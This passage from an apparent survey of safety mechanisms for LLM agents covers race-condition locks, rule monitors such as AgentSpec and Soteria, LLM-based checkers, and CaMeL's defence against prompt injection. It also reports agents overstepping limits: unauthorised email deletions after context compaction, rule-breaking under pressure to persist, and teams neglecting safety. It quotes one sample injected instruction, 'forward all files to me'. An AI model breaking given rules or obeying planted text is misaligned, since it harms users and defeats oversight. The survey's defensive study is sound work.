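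A lock solves this. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, and each agent must take it before checking and keep it until it has acted. If agent 1 takes the lock first, it finds the backup and deletes the original. Agent 2 then finds no original, so it keeps the backup. An atomic transaction has the same effect. The database carries out the check and the deletion as one step, and cancels that step if another change conflicts with it.

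In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of such protections. They ran sixteen operations, such as deleting a file or granting a permission, on a PostgreSQL database, and in most trials they made another program change the data at the worst possible moment. Some of these changes made the operation unsafe and others were harmless.

| Protection | Unsafe operations | Safe operations blocked | Median time |
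|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Separate check, then the operation | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Block if the record has changed at all | 0% | 36.4% | 0.10 ms |
| Operation that runs only if its safety conditions hold | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Transaction that retries after a conflict | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |
| Lock on the record | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |

The separate check did no better than no check. When the changes came at random times instead, a check immediately before the operation let unsafe operations through in at most 0.2% of attempts, so failures were rare but still possible.

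Another test closely resembles the backup example. A program may delete a file only if no record in a separate table refers to it. Even when the deletion command included this check, it deleted the file in all 100 trials in which another program was adding a reference at the same moment, because it could act on an outdated view of the data. Requiring both programs to take a lock on the file's record reduced unsafe deletions to zero and raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

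The larger drawbacks are waiting and the need for cooperation. If an agent takes the lock and spends a minute deciding what to do, everyone else waits for that minute. If it crashes, the others wait until the lock expires. Every program that can remove a backup must also use the lock, so the guarantee depends on an assumption about how the other programs behave, as in an assume-guarantee contract.

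The software itself also has to keep track of what the agent has read. One protection in the study blocked an operation if the record's version number had changed since the agent read it. When the language model supplied the old version number, it sometimes wrote the wrong one, and 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe operations, compared with none when the software stored the number.

Some systems offer no way to lock what an agent has checked until it acts. A web page can change while the model is deciding where to click, and a browser agent cannot combine its check and its click into one step (*Atomicity for Agents*, 2026). Where an engineer controls the tools, *Mind the Gap* (2025) suggests merging the checking and acting tools. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this and two other measures reduced the share of runs with flaws of this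 kind, where something can change between check and action, from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks.

### Rules that software checks before each call

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing an agent's rules. Each rule names an event, some conditions and a response. For example, a rule might check before any bank transfer whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, ask the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, run a fixed action or tell the language model to reconsider.

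AgentSpec guarantees that when an event monitored by a rule occurs, the software checks the rule's conditions and applies the rule's response if they all hold. It doesn't guarantee that the conditions identify every danger. For example, one rule forbids a household robot from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet. Software can check exactly whether an object is on the list, but a person has to decide what belongs on it.

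The benchmark results measure how good the rules were. Across ten categories of dangerous household instructions, the robot carried out up to 79% of those in a category without AgentSpec and none with it. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. On a benchmark of risky programs, AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe executions, and checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average. But Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmarks, so the results don't show how AgentSpec handles risks that nobody described. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, they caught 87% of the risky programs, but some protected only the files named in its examples, and one banned pouring altogether.

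A blocked agent may not know what to do next. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, therefore make the agent write a plan first. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model translates the written policy into formulas about sequences of tool calls, and people correct them.
2. The agent writes a plan as a small program. An automatic verifier checks that every path through the plan obeys the formulas and that the plan can't get stuck. If the check fails, the agent can revise the plan up to eight times.
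3. While the agent works, a monitor checks each call against the formulas and blocks any that would break one. The agent can then look for another route in its plan.

In 207 tasks with each of four language models, agents using Soteria never violated a formula. With AgentSpec, 46.5–93.0% of runs had no violations, depending on the model and the type of task. On airline customer-service tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% without a violation under Soteria, compared with 56% under the best alternative. The cost per task rose from about $0.34 to $0.80. On file and terminal tasks, the same model completed 18.6% with Soteria and 30.2% with no protection, but only 11.6% of the unprotected runs were both complete and free of violations.

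The perfect score follows from the design, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that define a violation. The score doesn't show that the formulas express the policy correctly, and He and colleagues had to correct some formulas and add others while auditing the results. The guarantee depends on the monitor. With plan verification but no monitor, 20% of GPT-5.4 mini's runs on airline tasks still contained a violation.

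A formula about tool calls can also fail to prevent the backup problem. Agent 1 obeys the formula "every deletion must follow a successful backup check", but the file is still lost. One of Soteria's airline formulas similarly requires the agent, before cancelling a reservation, to check that none of its flights has been flown, but a flight could depart between the check and the cancellation.

Other systems also cover more than single calls. *VIGIL* (2026) uses a solver to check the whole run against rules about order and history, and *MENTOR* (2026) builds a shield from procedural manuals and advises the agent on how to proceed. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied such monitoring to recorded attacks. Zheng and colleagues report that general-purpose rules caught about 70% of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs in one benchmark.

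### A language model as the checker

Many policies use terms that software can't evaluate directly, such as "private information". *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a second agent to evaluate them. A language model first extracts rules from policy documents and turns them into logical formulas. Before each action, the second agent gathers evidence and decides whether each statement in the relevant formulas, such as "the user has given consent", is true. Software then works out which rules the action would break.

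The final decision weighs the rules against each other. Each rule has a learned weight, and each option gets a score of e raised to the total weight of the rules it satisfies. Suppose deleting a user's data without consent would break a rule with weight 2, while refusing would break a rule with weight 3 about carrying out requests. The probability assigned to deleting is

e³ / (e³ + e²) ≈ 73%,

and refusing gets the other 27%. The checker permits an action if its probability exceeds that of not acting by at least a chosen threshold. The difference here is 46 percentage points, so a threshold of zero permits the deletion although it breaks a rule. A threshold of 50 points would block it.

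Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules may be wrong, and treating every rule as absolute would cause many false alarms. ShieldAgent therefore isn't a shield in the sense used for the cart. If the checking agent judges every statement correctly, the software correctly identifies the broken rules, but it still isn't guaranteed to block the action.

ShieldAgent's performance therefore has to be measured. On a benchmark with 960 instructions for web agents, it classified about 91% of runs correctly, raised false alarms on 4.8% and identified 90.1% of the broken rules. In a harder test, it gave feedback to a web agent while the agent worked on six kinds of site. The share of completed tasks that followed the policy rose from 23–68% to 51–81%, depending on the kind of site, so at least 19% of completed tasks on every kind still broke the policy.

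### Keeping instructions apart from data

An agent that reads email may find instructions there that an attacker wrote, a problem known as prompt injection. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 at Google DeepMind, tries to make such instructions powerless even if a model believes them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to remind Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is in a shared message channel:

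1. One language model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the address, it passes the messages to a second language model, which has no tools.
3. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before the reminder goes out, a policy checks these labels and allows or blocks the call.

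A message in the channel that contains the words "forward all files to me" can't add a forwarding step, because the model that writes the program never sees the message. The message might still cause the second model to return the attacker's address, but a policy that forbids sending to addresses from untrusted sources would keep the program from sending anything there.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add tool calls to the program, and that the labels follow any data taken from that text. These guarantees assume that the user's request is trustworthy and that the interpreter and labels are correct. Whether they prevent a particular harm depends on the policies. They don't cover mistakes by the first model, which may write a program that does the wrong thing. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the programs use a restricted form of Python that is still flexible enough to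 make strong guarantees about information flow difficult.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in everyday tasks, with comparable task performance. CaMeL's policies can still block legitimate work. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49 and blocked at least 17.

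CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about the future, such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or passed on", which CaMeL can't naturally express because it checks one call at a time. In a test, CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately unsafe programs, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues expected this gap because they had chosen rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express. CaMeLoT may reject safe programs, because it assumes that a loop could repeat any number of times. It could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo, and most of the other six depend on facts that aren't known until the program runs.

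### Teams that do worse than one agent

An agent can also follow every rule for its own part of a job while the team as a whole causes harm. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000.

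No program could treat every patient with sepsis and stay within budget. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget allowed treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and the teams usually gave safety less weight. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but at most about 5 for two less capable models.

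More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12–17 for the other models. A test on one task therefore doesn't predict how a team will behave on another.

The main explanation for the sepsis result is diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams, but for less of the difference in the news task.

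Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a safety document for the whole system, written by the manager, and a programmer serving as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the code. Across the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. The safety lead alone added 26 points and the document alone added 15. These experiments used only Claude models.

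The agents in those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different user but share a resource. It compared teams of these agents with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone, in 77 scenarios. The first two rows of the table show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

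| Shared resource | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for merging code | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

The teams in the table could exchange messages. In the computing task, many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at some point in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen.

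A fourth environment shows the same flaw as the backup example. Agents prepared a group food order or a booking, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94–99% of completed team runs, someone sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But only 47–67% of runs had the message in that agent's context window when it placed the order. The order followed the request in 56–68% of runs if the agent had the message, and in 19–36% if it didn't.

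Paliskara and colleagues then added a rule that blocks the order while the agent has unread messages. They reran failed team runs with and without the rule. With Opus 5, 73.1% succeeded with the rule and 45.5% without it. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%. Software can enforce this rule exactly, but the rule guarantees only that the agent has received the messages, not that it will respect them. Letting only a team leader place the order made almost no difference, although a leader helped in the computing task.

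### Do agents break more rules in longer tasks?

Even if the risk per tool call stays the same, the total risk grows over a long task. Several studies from 2026 suggest that the risk per call can also rise, because the agent may lose a rule it was given. When the context window fills up, many systems replace the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gave an agent an inbox to clean up and told it not to delete emails without approval. The agent made no unauthorised deletions in 100 sessions before compaction, but it made some in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the rule. Restating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13.

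*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this loss from a gradual one, in which the rule stays in the context window but has less influence as the text grows. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found this gradual loss for prohibitions but not for instructions to do something. One possible reason is that each time an agent follows an instruction such as "end with a reference number", it leaves itself an example to copy, while obeying a prohibition leaves none.

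*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction barely affected how well two models with very large context windows completed long tasks. This doesn't contradict the inbox experiment, because an agent could still finish its task after losing a side rule.

Agents also break rules that they remember. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave four models long tasks that they could complete only by breaking a documented rule. Making the agents more persistent raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3%. The rate stayed high when the user was silent or expressed trust, and returned to roughly its original level only when the user questioned the reason for each action. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), almost all violations came after the agent had received the rule, and in most of the runs examined the agent had written it down before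 acting.

These studies compare conditions before and after compaction, or with and without persistence, so they don't show that length alone causes violations. They do give a reason to enforce rules outside the model, because compaction can't remove a rule from a shield's code and an agent's persistence doesn't change what the shield permits.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to AI systems in general. Such a system needs a world model that describes what its actions could cause, a safety specification that states what must hold, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. The world model needs to cover only the future effects that matter to the specification, and where possible it should include too many outcomes rather than too few.

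This programme is appealing because a proof covers every case the model allows, not only the cases somebody tested. It worked on a small scale in the database experiments, where the possible changes were known, the safety conditions were explicit, and no unsafe operation got through.

The main objection is that the proof is easier to get right than the world model and the specification, so errors will occur in those two. The same experiments support this. When Zheng and colleagues removed the condition that an operation must still be authorised, 8% of decisions led to unsafe operations. They also tested five dangers that the conditions did not cover, such as granting a permission after its approval had expired, and the check let through all five in every trial.

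The objection still applies when the world model is learned from data. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review, argues that accurate predictions aren't enough to show that a world model is safe to use. Errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions, and can persist when the system updates itself.

Supporters of formal methods reply that an agent can measure and correct such errors. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that the agent keeps refining as it acts, with a measurable error and a formal structure that a verifier can analyse. Soteria already does something similar on a small scale by comparing the result of each call with what the tool was supposed to do, and stopping the agent if they differ. This check catches some wrong models, but only after the tool has run. As with the cart on the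 wet rail, there may be no sign that the model is wrong until the harm has happened.

A model that includes more outcomes than can actually occur is practical when an action has few possible effects. A file deletion either succeeds or fails, so the model can list both outcomes. But an email can lead its reader to do almost anything, so a verifier that allowed for every possible reaction would reject every email. An engineer can still make narrower guarantees about the tool calls themselves, such as who may receive the agent's emails and how many it may send in a day.
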